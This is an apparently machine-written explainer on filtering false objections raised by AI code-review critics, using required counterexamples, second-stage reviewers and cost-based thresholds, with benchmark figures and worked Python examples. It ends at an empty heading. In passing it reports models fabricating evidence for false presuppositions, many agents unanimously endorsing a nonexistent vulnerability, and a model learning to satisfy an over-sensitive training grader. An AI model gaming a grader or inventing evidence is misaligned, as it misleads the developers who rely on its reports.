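# Filtering AI critics' objections by required evidence or a second review

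## Why harsh critics raise false objections

A critic is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, asked to find flaws in a piece of work. The work may be a program, a mathematical proof, a chip design or a report. Software teams run critics over new code before it goes into a product, security researchers use them to look for vulnerabilities, and AI companies use them to check what other models produce. An objection is a critic's claim that a specific flaw exists.

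Some objections are wrong but look as detailed and confident as the right ones can. A harsh critic, which is instructed to assume that flaws exist and to report as many as it can, usually finds more real flaws but also raises more false objections. The two main ways to filter out the false ones are to accept an objection only if it comes with evidence that somebody else can check, and to have a second reviewer judge each objection.

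### One bug, five objections

Suppose a programmer wants a Python function that takes a non-empty list of numbers and returns the median, which for a list of even length is the mean of the two middle values. A colleague writes this:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function has one bug. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, and the right answer is 2.5. A harsh critic reads it and reports five problems:

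1. Lists of even length give the wrong answer.
2. Lists of odd length give the wrong answer too, because the index is off by one.
3. Sorting scrambles the caller's original list.
4. An empty list makes the function crash.
5. Sorting is too slow for very long lists.

The first objection is true. The second and third are wrong about Python, since the index does land on the middle element of an odd list, and `sorted` returns a new list without changing the original. The last two are trickier because they rest on true facts. An empty list does crash the function, and there are faster ways to find a median, but the request ruled out empty lists and set no speed limit, so neither is a flaw here. The critic has therefore raised four false alarms, or objections to flaws that don't exist.

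Precision is the share of reported objections that are true, here 1 in 5, or 20%. Recall is the share of real flaws that are reported, here 1 in 1, or 100%. A critic that approved the function would have raised no false objections, but its recall would have been zero. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) scores critiques similarly. It splits each critique into small claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are factual, and recall is the share of a reference critique's claims that the scored critique covers.

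Counting claim by claim matters because a correct verdict can rest on a false objection. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models a hardware module's specification and one version of its code in Verilog, a language for describing chips, and asked whether the code was correct or buggy. One of the weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but named the actual defect in only 41% of them. Across all 12 models, though, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts cited the real defect.

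### What a harsher instruction changes

A critic can be thought of as scoring each piece of work for how likely it is to be wrong, and objecting when the score passes a threshold. Flawed work tends to score higher than sound work, but the scores overlap. An instruction to report as many faults as possible lowers the threshold without improving the scores, so the critic objects to more sound work as well as more flawed work.

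Signal detection theory puts this into numbers, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that oversee recommendations. Let H be the share of flawed work that a critic objects to, and F the share of sound work that it objects to. The standard formulas are:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well the critic tells flawed work from sound. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem it requires, and a more negative value means that it objects more readily. On this account a harsher instruction mostly moves c.

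In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) ran an experiment that roughly fits this question. They gave five models short programs, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the code met its stated requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, while the fullest also asked for an explanation and a corrected program after a "no". On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, switching from the shortest prompt to the fullest reduced the number of buggy programs GPT-4o missed from four to zero, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120.

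For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same problems, the published error rates give a d′ of 2.6 with the short prompt and 2.9 with the full one, while c moves from −0.67 to −1.07. The small gain in sensitivity comes from catching three more bugs, so it is weak evidence of a real improvement. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a similar shift among models that grade answers. Accuracy was comparable across 60 designs, but the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. One exception is Mistral Small, which rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more buggy ones when Jin and Chen asked it for an explanation on HumanEval.

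None of those prompts told a model to assume that flaws exist. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) came closer in *CR-Bench*, which tested two code-review agents on 174 past changes to open-source software, each with a known bug. One agent read each change once. The other went back over its own review with instructions to find bugs it had missed. A separate model classed every comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion, or noise, meaning something wrong, irrelevant or insignificant.

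| Model | Agent | Recall of the known bug | Share of comments that were noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One reading | 27.0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | Told to look for missed bugs | 32.8% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | One reading | 18.4% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to look for missed bugs | 27.6% | 52% |

The harsher instruction worked, and false objections doubled. The comparison is imperfect because the second agent also got extra passes over the code, which might have changed its output under any instruction.

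Pushing critics to report more also seems to raise recall by less as models improve. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 code changes with known bugs, and compared a prompt that favoured only important findings with one that encouraged comprehensiveness. On bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, the comprehensive prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 2.7 findings per review to 4.4, and its recall within the top ten findings from 71.5% to 78.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 went from 5.8 findings to 9.3, but its recall rose only from 86.0% to 87.2%. Some of the extra findings may be real bugs rather than false alarms, because the benchmark records only one bug per change.

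A lower threshold may not be the only cause. The instruction "Assume that there are flaws" also contains a factual claim, which is false when the work is sound, and language models are not good at contradicting false claims that a prompt presupposes. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models with reasoning enabled still failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims when the question presupposed them most strongly. About 12% of the failures examined involved fabricated evidence. Those questions were not requests for code review, so this is an analogy. But Pereira and colleagues similarly suspected that GPT-5-mini might be unable to disagree when a prompt implied that more issues remained.

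Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed in broad terms that the logic was wrong, often without a testable example. Another 14.1% relied on unstated requirements, 13.2% on nonexistent boundary errors, and 11.7% on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about style and speed were rare. Mahmud found much the same in hardware, where models misapplied the rules of Verilog, made up requirements about timing or reset style, and objected to legal constructs.

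Asking the same critic again does little to fix these problems. When Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models and took the majority, accuracy did not improve, because 93–94% of the modules received five identical votes. Using many agents can fail too. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the OpenSSL encryption library.

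### Why false alarms dominate when most work is sound

A critic's precision depends on how much of the work is flawed in the first place. GPT-5.4, in Mahmud's test, flagged 96.5% of the buggy modules and 28.9% of the correct ones. Give it 1,000 modules of which 50 are buggy, and the sum is:

(50 × 0.965) / (50 × 0.965 + 950 × 0.289) ≈ 48 / (48 + 275) ≈ 15%

On the benchmark, where half of the modules are buggy by design, the same reviewer has a precision of 77%. The model is the same in both cases, but when most of the work is sound, the critic has far more chances to raise a false objection than a correct one. Because of this base-rate effect, precision on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to the precision a team will get on its own code.

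Better critics raise fewer false objections. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the best reviewers in the study, flagged only 1.8% of correct modules, which gives a precision of about 74% on the same 1,000 modules. If 10 of the 1,000 were buggy, its precision would drop to about 35%.

The effect also explains why harshness does so much harm. GPT-5.4 already catches nearly every buggy module, so a harsher prompt could add at most two true flags among the 50 buggy modules. Each percentage point added to the false rejection rate adds nine or ten false flags among the 950 sound ones. The same arithmetic applies within a long document, where one flawed step may sit among hundreds of sound steps that the critic could wrongly flag.

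According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the maintainers of curl, an open-source data-transfer tool, permanently closed their bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The models were only part of the cause, because bounties also give people a reason to submit weak reports.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI had run into the tradeoff in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) needed a way to tell whether a critique had found a real problem, because human raters struggle to verify obscure claims about unfamiliar code. They had contractors insert subtle errors into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors were also supposed to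 check that a critic missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program without knowing where each came from. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that predicts these ratings, and then trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

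Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, as expected, since a longer list is more likely to contain any particular item. Models that hallucinated bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. Training alone made CriticGPT more conservative, with higher precision and lower recall.

To get some of the recall back, they added a search when the critic runs, which they called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). It goes as follows:

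1. The program forces the critic to quote a passage from the code and comment on it, and samples four such continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the best two survive.
3. The program forces each survivor to quote and criticise another passage, and the process runs for four rounds, which yields 28 candidate critiques.
4. The program picks the candidate with the highest value of reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

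A larger length modifier favours longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also make more spurious claims, while a smaller one favours short, careful critiques. Across the four settings the researchers tried, critiques quoted two to five passages on average. Adjusting the modifier let the researchers choose a balance between finding bugs and avoiding spurious claims without retraining the critic, though they did not know which balance was best for producing training data. People who edited CriticGPT's output achieved a better balance than models alone, largely by deleting comments.

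FSBS ranks critiques by how much raters would probably like them, without running the code to check whether their claims are true. McAleese and colleagues conceded that the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks was still quite high. They also tested mostly short snippets, and the critic had no way to look through a larger codebase. Later reviewers removed that limit. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at OpenAI that can access the whole repository and run code. However, the agents that Yang and colleagues tested could also run the code under review, and they spent only about 8% of their turns doing so.

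### Two filters

The first filter requires a witness, which is evidence attached to an objection that lets someone else check it. For code, the natural witness is a counterexample, meaning an input that meets the stated conditions and makes the program fail. The critic of the median function could submit [1, 2, 3, 4], and anyone could run it and see that the function returns 3 instead of 2.5. No such list exists for the supposed off-by-one error. An empty list would crash the function, but the stated conditions exclude it, so the check has to cover those conditions as well as the crash. The check also needs an oracle, which is a source for the correct result, such as a specification or a reference solution. Where nothing can be run, the witness may be a cited line or a quotation. The filter can reject a true objection if the critic fails to produce a witness for it.

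The second filter sends each objection to a second-stage reviewer, a model or person that judges the critic's objections and does not search for new flaws. *Adversarial Review* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the code change and a colleague's review, and asks whether every flagged issue is "actually a real bug". The prompt also asks for bugs the colleague missed, which makes the model partly a critic again. A second-stage reviewer can judge objections that no test settles, such as the complaint about speed, by checking the request and finding that it set no limit. But it can also share the critic's mistakes, or reason its way into rejecting a true objection. Sometimes it will be unable to decide, so someone has to decide beforehand whether to keep or drop the objection in that case.

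## Deciding what happens to an unproved objection

The default rule determines whether the filter keeps or discards an objection that nobody has proved or refuted. The rule matters because refuting an objection usually takes much more work than proving one.

The list [1, 2, 3, 4] is enough to prove that the median function has a bug. The critic also claims that the function fails on lists of odd length, and refuting that requires showing that it works on every such list. A thousand passing tests wouldn't show this, because the next list might fail. Here a short argument is enough, because the middle element of a list of length 2k + 1 has index k, and Python's integer division of 2k + 1 by 2 gives k. Most real programs are too long and complex for an argument like that.

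The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on that line, mentions an exception for functions with finitely many possible inputs, because a programmer can try them all.

When a critic can't produce a failing input, either the bug doesn't exist or the critic failed to trigger it. Some real bugs appear only when two users save the same file at the same instant, or only on a machine the critic can't use. Not finding a failing input is still some evidence that the bug doesn't exist, and that evidence is stronger when the critic is better at finding failing inputs for real bugs.

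A filter that requires a witness discards unproved objections by default, while other filters keep them. The review tool in *OpenCodeReview* (2026) has a separate module that rereads each comment and deletes it only if the code change directly contradicts it, so a comment about something elsewhere in the codebase is kept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, a system that sorts warnings about Android drivers and keeps any that a program analyser can't rule out.

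On its makers' benchmark, OpenCodeReview had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, depending on the underlying model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had higher recall (23–29%) with two of the models tested, but its precision was only 7–8%. OpenCodeReview's makers credit their filter for the difference. They may be right, but the two systems also differ in how they search for bugs, so we can't tell from these figures how much the filter contributed.

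### When a comment is worth making

Whether to keep an unproved objection depends on how likely it is to be true and on what each kind of mistake costs. In December 2025 Trębacz and colleagues published a formula for the value of a review comment:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage that a false alarm does on top of the checking. Saying nothing has a value of zero, so the comment is worth making if:

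pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

p(S + F) > V + F

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

The right-hand side of the last line is the break-even probability. The post itself stops at the formula, but the threshold follows directly.

Two invented cases show how much it can change. In both, a real bug creates 300 minutes of work if it gets through.

- **Cheap checking.** Each objection comes with a test that anyone can run. Checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The break-even is (5 + 10) / (300 + 10), or 4.8%. The team should hear about an objection even if it has a 19 in 20 chance of being wrong.
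- **Costly false alarms.** Each objection takes an hour to check, and a false one holds up a release at a cost of another 240 minutes. The break-even is (60 + 240) / (300 + 240), or 55.6%.

If checking an objection is more trouble than the flaw it points out, the break-even probability is above 100%, so the objection isn't worth raising even when it's certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

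It can be right to report an objection that is probably false, and the same logic is common elsewhere. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A team can easily make that mistake here by counting S both as a benefit of commenting on a bug and as a cost of missing it through silence. This counts the bug twice, and in the release example it would lower the break-even from 56% to 36%.

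Getting the numbers is harder. Checking a comment can take much longer than a manager would guess. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of checking that it was right. A less patient reader would have dismissed the comment, which would then have saved nothing. If readers act on only half of the correct comments, the expected saving halves too, and the break-even in the release example rises from 56% to 77%. A witness shortens the check and makes a correct comment harder to dismiss.

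F is also hard to estimate, because a false alarm makes people less inclined to read the next comment. F probably grows with the number of false alarms they have already seen, so a team can't weigh each comment independently.

To estimate p, a critic can attach a confidence score to each objection, but the score may not match how often the critic is right. Elkan discusses a similar problem with naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model. Their probabilities tend to be too extreme, but they usually rank cases in the right order, so he recommends finding the cutoff by experiment. A team could find its own cutoff this way, using a sample of objections it has already found to be right or wrong.

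A filter can also use developers' reactions to past objections. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit that developers had responded to. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, while the rest led to discussion. Simple classifiers trained to predict rejection reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of up to 76%. If the score is for the rejected comments, that is only slightly better than predicting rejection every time, which would score about 72%.

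### OpenAI's code reviewer

The formula comes from an account of the code reviewer that OpenAI launched in September 2025 as part of Codex, its coding agent. Although OpenAI calls it a reviewer, it is a critic because it searches for flaws itself. Once a team turns it on, it reads each pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) and posts comments there. By October 2025 it was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside.

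Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to keep the ratio of useful comments to noise high. They tried to raise recall only where that ratio wouldn't suffer. They reasoned that developers bypass a noisy tool, which then catches nothing.

The developers let teams adjust the balance with instructions, which can move the reviewer along a precision-recall frontier, the set of best available combinations of precision and recall. In their guidelines, the developers ask for only the most critical and certain problems at one end and as many findings as possible at the other. A team can put its preference in AGENTS.md, for a whole repository or a single package, so code that handles payments can have a lower threshold for reporting problems than an experimental script.

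Better tools and training improve the trade-off between catching problems and raising false alarms. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it for code review improved it further. This makes sense because many false objections come from missing context. In one case from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a tool warned about an input problem and the developer replied that the check was four lines above.

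Part of the evidence for these gains is a test reported in OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), in which experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Trębacz conceded in her talk that even such engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. That was one reason for deploying the reviewer and watching what code authors did.

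Authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex in the cloud. The reviewer commented on 36% of these Codex-written pull requests. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

The 52.7% figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because authors sometimes make a harmless change just to satisfy a reviewer and sometimes leave a real problem for later. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

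Cynthia and colleagues offer an outside check. They collected 54,713 comments that three AI tools had made on public Python projects, and counted how many had been marked as resolved:

| Tool | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's, although developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. The three tools comment on different things, which may be why Codex looks like the worst. Of the resolved Codex comments, 88.6% concerned code that did the wrong thing or lacked a needed function, compared with 18.1% for Copilot. Another 19.8% of the resolved Copilot comments were about documentation, and developers often find those easier to accept than to dispute.

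An unresolved comment isn't necessarily false either. The three tools left 15,652 comments unresolved, and only 1,056 of these got any reply. The researchers read 470 of those discussions and found that developers had accepted the suggestion in 114 cases without marking it as resolved, called the design intentional in 112, and called the suggestion incorrect in only 67. Nobody knows how the comments without a reply would divide among these categories. Other studies are less favourable to AI reviewers. Besides the low acceptance of CodeRabbit, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found, in 278,790 review conversations, that related code changes were more common when humans reviewed human-written code than when AI agents took part.

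It is less clear how much recall the precision-first approach loses, since the post describes the loss only as modest. On the OpenCodeReview benchmark, Codex had a recall of 5% and a precision of 28%. OpenCodeReview's makers suspect that Codex stops searching too early on most changes, which would be a different problem from a cautious threshold. In either case, when such a reviewer raises no objections, that is weak evidence that the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee, and OpenAI recommends its tool as an addition to human review.

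They also tested how much computation the reviewer needs, by varying how much it could use on code where people had already confirmed the review comments. With a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the known serious issues. More computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. When they cut the budget, performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by a person. The test counted only known issues, so it couldn't measure the quality of any new ones the reviewer found.

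OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade programs while it trains a model to write code. Those graders may be over-sensitive, and the formula helps explain why. No person has to check each objection, so V is close to zero, and one wrong penalty among many does little harm, so F is small. The break-even probability is therefore low. A training grader can also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the author intended.

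However, F isn't zero in training. A model that learns to satisfy the criteria of an over-sensitive grader may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, which people find annoying to review, so Trębacz and colleagues train the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

### Combining the two filters

A team can combine an evidence rule with a second-stage reviewer. The following example uses invented numbers to compare the ways of doing so.

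A codebase has 40 real flaws. A harsh critic raises 200 objections, 36 true and 164 false, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 18%. The evidence rule passes 60% of the true objections and 2% of the false ones. A false objection might pass by relying on a forbidden input, like the empty list in the median example. The second-stage reviewer passes 85% of the true objections and 25% of the false ones.

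Filter recall is the share of true objections that a filter passes. Overall recall is filter recall times the critic's recall, which for the evidence rule is 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%.

If an objection has to pass both filters, the pass rates multiply. This keeps 0.60 × 0.85 = 51% of the true objections and 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5% of the false ones. The alternative is to report every objection that has evidence and let the reviewer judge the rest. An objection is then dropped only if both filters reject it, which keeps 1 − (0.40 × 0.15) = 94% of the true objections and 1 − (0.98 × 0.75) = 26.5% of the false ones.

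| Rule | True objections reported | False objections reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36.0 | 164.0 | 18% | 90% |
| Evidence alone | 21.6 | 3.3 | 87% | 54% |
| Reviewer alone | 30.6 | 41.0 | 43% | 77% |
| Both required | 18.4 | 0.8 | 96% | 46% |
| Evidence first, reviewer judges the rest | 33.8 | 43.5 | 44% | 85% |

The counts are averages. Checking evidence first and having the reviewer judge only the unproved objections is better on both measures than using the reviewer alone, because it keeps proved objections that the reviewer would have thrown out. These are 3.2 true objections and 2.5 false ones, a higher share of true objections than in the reviewer's own list.

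The other choices trade precision for recall, and the break-even probability can settle them. To use it, divide the 200 objections by what each filter made of them:

| Evidence | Reviewer | True | False | Chance of being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Approves | 18.4 | 0.8 | 96% |
| Yes | Rejects | 3.2 | 2.5 | 57% |
| No | Approves | 12.2 | 40.2 | 23% |
| No | Rejects | 2.2 | 120.5 | 2% |

Before the reviewer looks at them, the unproved objections have an 8% chance of being true (14.4 out of 175), compared with 18% for the whole list. The break-even was 4.8% when objections are quick to check, so even these are worth reporting, and a strict evidence rule would be a mistake. The team should drop only the objections that both filters rejected. Under the formula, this rule saves 156 hours of work in total, compared with 136 for reporting everything and 105 for the evidence rule alone.

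When false alarms waste more time, an objection is worth reporting only if its chance of being true is above 55.6%. An unproved objection has only a 23% chance even when the reviewer approves it, so it should not be reported. The evidence rule alone now does best, saving 70 hours, while requiring both filters saves 69. Reporting all proved objections and letting the reviewer decide on the rest would lose 82 hours, and reporting everything would lose 676.

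These totals use the same checking time for proved and unproved objections. In practice, proved objections usually take less time to check, which would strengthen the case for requiring evidence. The totals also leave out the cost of running the filters. If an objection must pass both filters, looking for evidence first leaves the reviewer about 25 objections to judge instead of 200. If the reviewer instead judges only the objections that lack evidence, it still has 175 to read.

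### When both filters make the same mistakes

All of the combined figures depend on the filters erring independently. This means that the reviewer is as likely to approve a true objection without evidence as a true objection with it, and the same goes for false objections. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers often assume this about pairs of diagnostic tests because it simplifies the mathematics, even though real test results may be correlated.

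There are good reasons to doubt it here. A bug that depends on precise timing is hard to reproduce and hard for a reviewer to confirm by reading. The critic and the reviewer can also share a misunderstanding. If both think that the median function should accept an empty list, the critic will submit a crash as evidence and the reviewer will approve the objection. This may happen even when they are different language models, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes.

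For two filters that pass shares a and b of the true objections, the general formulas are:

- passed by both: ab + c
- passed by at least one: a + b − ab − c

where c is the covariance, which is zero if the filters are independent and positive if they tend to agree. The same formulas apply to the false objections, with their own pass rates and covariance.

At the extreme, suppose that the reviewer approves every objection that has evidence, whether the objection is true or false, while its overall pass rates stay the same. Requiring both filters then gives 87% precision and 54% recall, the same as requiring evidence alone. Accepting objections that have evidence and sending the rest to the reviewer gives 43% precision and 77% recall, the same as using the reviewer alone. If the overlap is halfway between independence and this extreme, requiring both filters gives 91% precision and 50% recall,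 and sending only the objections without evidence to the reviewer gives 43% and 81%.

Correlation between the filters can help or hurt. If both filters must approve an objection, correlation helps when they tend to lose the same true objections, because fewer are lost in total, but hurts when they tend to pass the same false ones. If one filter's approval is enough, these effects are reversed. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues set out these rules for medicine, with an example from real patients, in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (2024).

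The patients had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, counting a patient as positive after either result should have caught 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the detection rate stayed at 90%. The second test also added fewer false alarms than independence would predict: 86.4% of the healthy patients tested negative both times, against an expected 81.1%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the errors were clearly not independent among the 1,299 people without cancer.

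A team can check for the same problem by running both filters on a sample of objections it already knows to be true or false, and counting how often the filters agree. Testing each filter on a different sample would not show the overlap. In the extreme case above, the reviewer still passes 85% of all true objections, but only 62.5% of the true objections that lack evidence, which are the ones it would need to recover.

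## Requiring a failing input, test or crash

The filter recall of an evidence rule depends on how good critics are at making faulty code fail. For code, the procedure has five steps:

1. The critic states which property the code violates.
2. The critic writes an input or a test that should show the violation.
3. A validator, a small program that knows the rules for inputs, checks that the input is legal.
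4. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment where bad code can't do any damage, runs the code on the input.
5. An oracle confirms that the output is wrong.

A single test was enough to end the OpenSSL false alarm that more than 80 agents had endorsed.

The procedure uses the logical definition of a counterexample, as does REFUTE, a benchmark from February 2025. A program is correct if the proposition P(x) holds for every input x that satisfies the conditions C(x). A counterexample is an input for which C(x) is true and P(x) is false. The validator tests C(x) and the oracle tests P(x).

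### A worked example

Suppose a function has to take a list of two or more whole numbers, each between −1,000 and 1,000, and return the largest product of two numbers at different positions in the list. Somebody writes this:

```python
def max_product(nums):
    s = sorted(nums)
    return s[-1] * s[-2]
```

A critic objects that two negative numbers can have the largest product, and submits [-5, -4, 1, 2]. The filter looks like this:

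```python
def legal(nums):
    return len(nums) >= 2 and all(
        type(n) is int and -1000 <= n <= 1000 for n in nums)

def oracle(nums):
    return max(nums[i] * nums[j]
               for i in range(len(nums)) for j in range(i))

def accept(nums):
    return legal(nums) and max_product(nums) != oracle(nums)
```

The list is legal. The function returns 2 × 1 = 2, while the oracle tries every pair and finds (−5) × (−4) = 20, so the filter accepts the objection. A real filter would also count a crash or an endless loop on a legal input as a failure.

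The filter rejects [7], which crashes the function but is too short to be a legal input. It also rejects [5, 5, 2], because the function and the oracle both return 25. A critic who misread "different positions" as "different values" would expect 10.

The oracle in this example is a slow program that is easy to get right. For a list of n numbers it checks n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is fast enough for the short lists that make good counterexamples. For most software, such as a social network, nobody can write a slow but obviously correct version to use as an oracle.

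A failing input proves that the code has a bug, but not that the critic has explained the bug correctly. Suppose the critic claims that the function mishandles repeated numbers, and submits [-5, -5, 1]. The function returns −5 instead of 25, so the filter accepts the objection. The explanation is still false, because the negative numbers cause the failure and [5, 5, 1] works. Somebody who trusted the explanation could add special handling for repeated numbers and leave the real bug in place. The critic should therefore state the suspected property first, so that a person or a program can vary the input and see whether that property makes a difference.

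### How often models find a failing input

The REFUTE benchmark contains 324 incorrect submissions to Codeforces, a programming contest website. OpenAI's o3-mini (high), one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, found counterexamples for under 9% of them, although it could solve an estimated 48% of the problems itself, based on its rating.

If filter recall were only 9%, an evidence rule would throw out more than nine in ten true objections. But that figure is too low, even for models of that period, for two reasons. The benchmark's developers filtered out submissions that random search could break, so ordinary bugs would have been easier to demonstrate. The models also had to find the bug as well as the input, whereas a critic with a true objection already knows roughly what goes wrong, which is a large part of the task.

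Later results are much higher. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that attacks contest submissions. They chose submissions that had passed a public dataset's tests but failed the contest's official ones, so these bugs were also fairly subtle.

The agent starts by trying to break its own tools. It tries to get illegal inputs past the validator and looks for unusual legal inputs that the validator wrongly rejects. It then tests the checker, the program that decides whether an output is correct, with plausible wrong answers and unusual correct ones. Whenever it finds a flaw, it repairs the tool. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

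Next the agent runs small experiments on the submission. If it suspects that a program can't handle a disconnected graph, it runs the program on a graph with two isolated points. It then generates three kinds of full attack: random or extreme inputs, inputs that a language model designs to trigger the suspected bug, and inputs that exploit weak hash functions. The expected output always comes from running a verified solution, not from the model. If an attack fails, the agent uses the result to revise its input, up to five times.

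DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the submissions, but only 23.8% with its reasoning turned off. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 35.7%. Part of the rise from 9% to 65% comes from differences between the tests, because they used different sets of programs and CodeHacker also counts inputs that make a program run out of time or memory. Brute force explains little of the rise, though. When Shi and colleagues removed the random and extreme inputs, GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell by only 1.3 points.

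Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, come closest to measuring filter recall. They gave 12 models 173 buggy programs that language models had written for contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. Each model first classified a program as buggy or correct. If it classified the program as buggy, it wrote a test consisting of an input and an expected output. The test counted only if the input was legal, the buggy program failed the test and an accepted human solution passed it.

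The first column below is therefore the critic's recall, the second is roughly the filter recall of an evidence rule, and the third is overall recall.

| Model | Called the program buggy | Wrote a working test after calling it buggy | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.7% | 90.9% | 75.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.0% | 89.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 77.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 59.7% | 48.0% |
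| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 57.2% | 23.2% | 13.3% |
| Mean of all 12 | 71.4% | 66.6% | 49.9% |

With Claude Opus 4.6, an evidence rule would have lost about one in eleven correct verdicts. In the invented codebase with 36 true objections, a filter with 60% recall kept about 22, and one with 91% recall would keep about 33. Newer models have come out since the study, so the best figure today is probably higher.

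Models that are good at writing code aren't necessarily good at finding inputs that make it fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems itself, more than any other model, but its filter recall was below average. The models had little trouble writing legal inputs. When the researchers told them that every program had a bug, 86% of their inputs were legal on average, but only 64% made the buggy program and the accepted solution give different answers.

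The middle column may understate the filter's recall. A model can call a program buggy for the wrong reason, and if it then fails to write a working test, the rule hasn't discarded a correct objection. The study also tested models that couldn't run the program, and an agent that can run it and try again should do better. In CodeHacker, letting GPT-5-Mini revise failed attacks raised its success rate from 46.6% to 51.4%.

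However, the 91% figure shouldn't be expected to hold in large codebases. Contest programs are short and have precise rules, but in a large codebase a critic may have to set up a database, three user accounts and a fake payment service before it can run anything.

A model that called every program buggy would score 100% in the first column, because the set contained no correct programs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) raises the same problem with another benchmark, UOJ-Bench, where a system that rejects every program gets the right verdict on all 1,525 faulty ones without finding a counterexample.

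Telling a critic to assume that flaws exist can uncover bugs that a neutral reading misses. Bansal and colleagues took programs that a model had wrongly called correct and told the same model that each one had a bug. On average, it then wrote a working test for 33.6% of them. Requiring the critic to make the code fail as well should filter out many of the false alarms that this instruction causes.

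### When a failing run misleads

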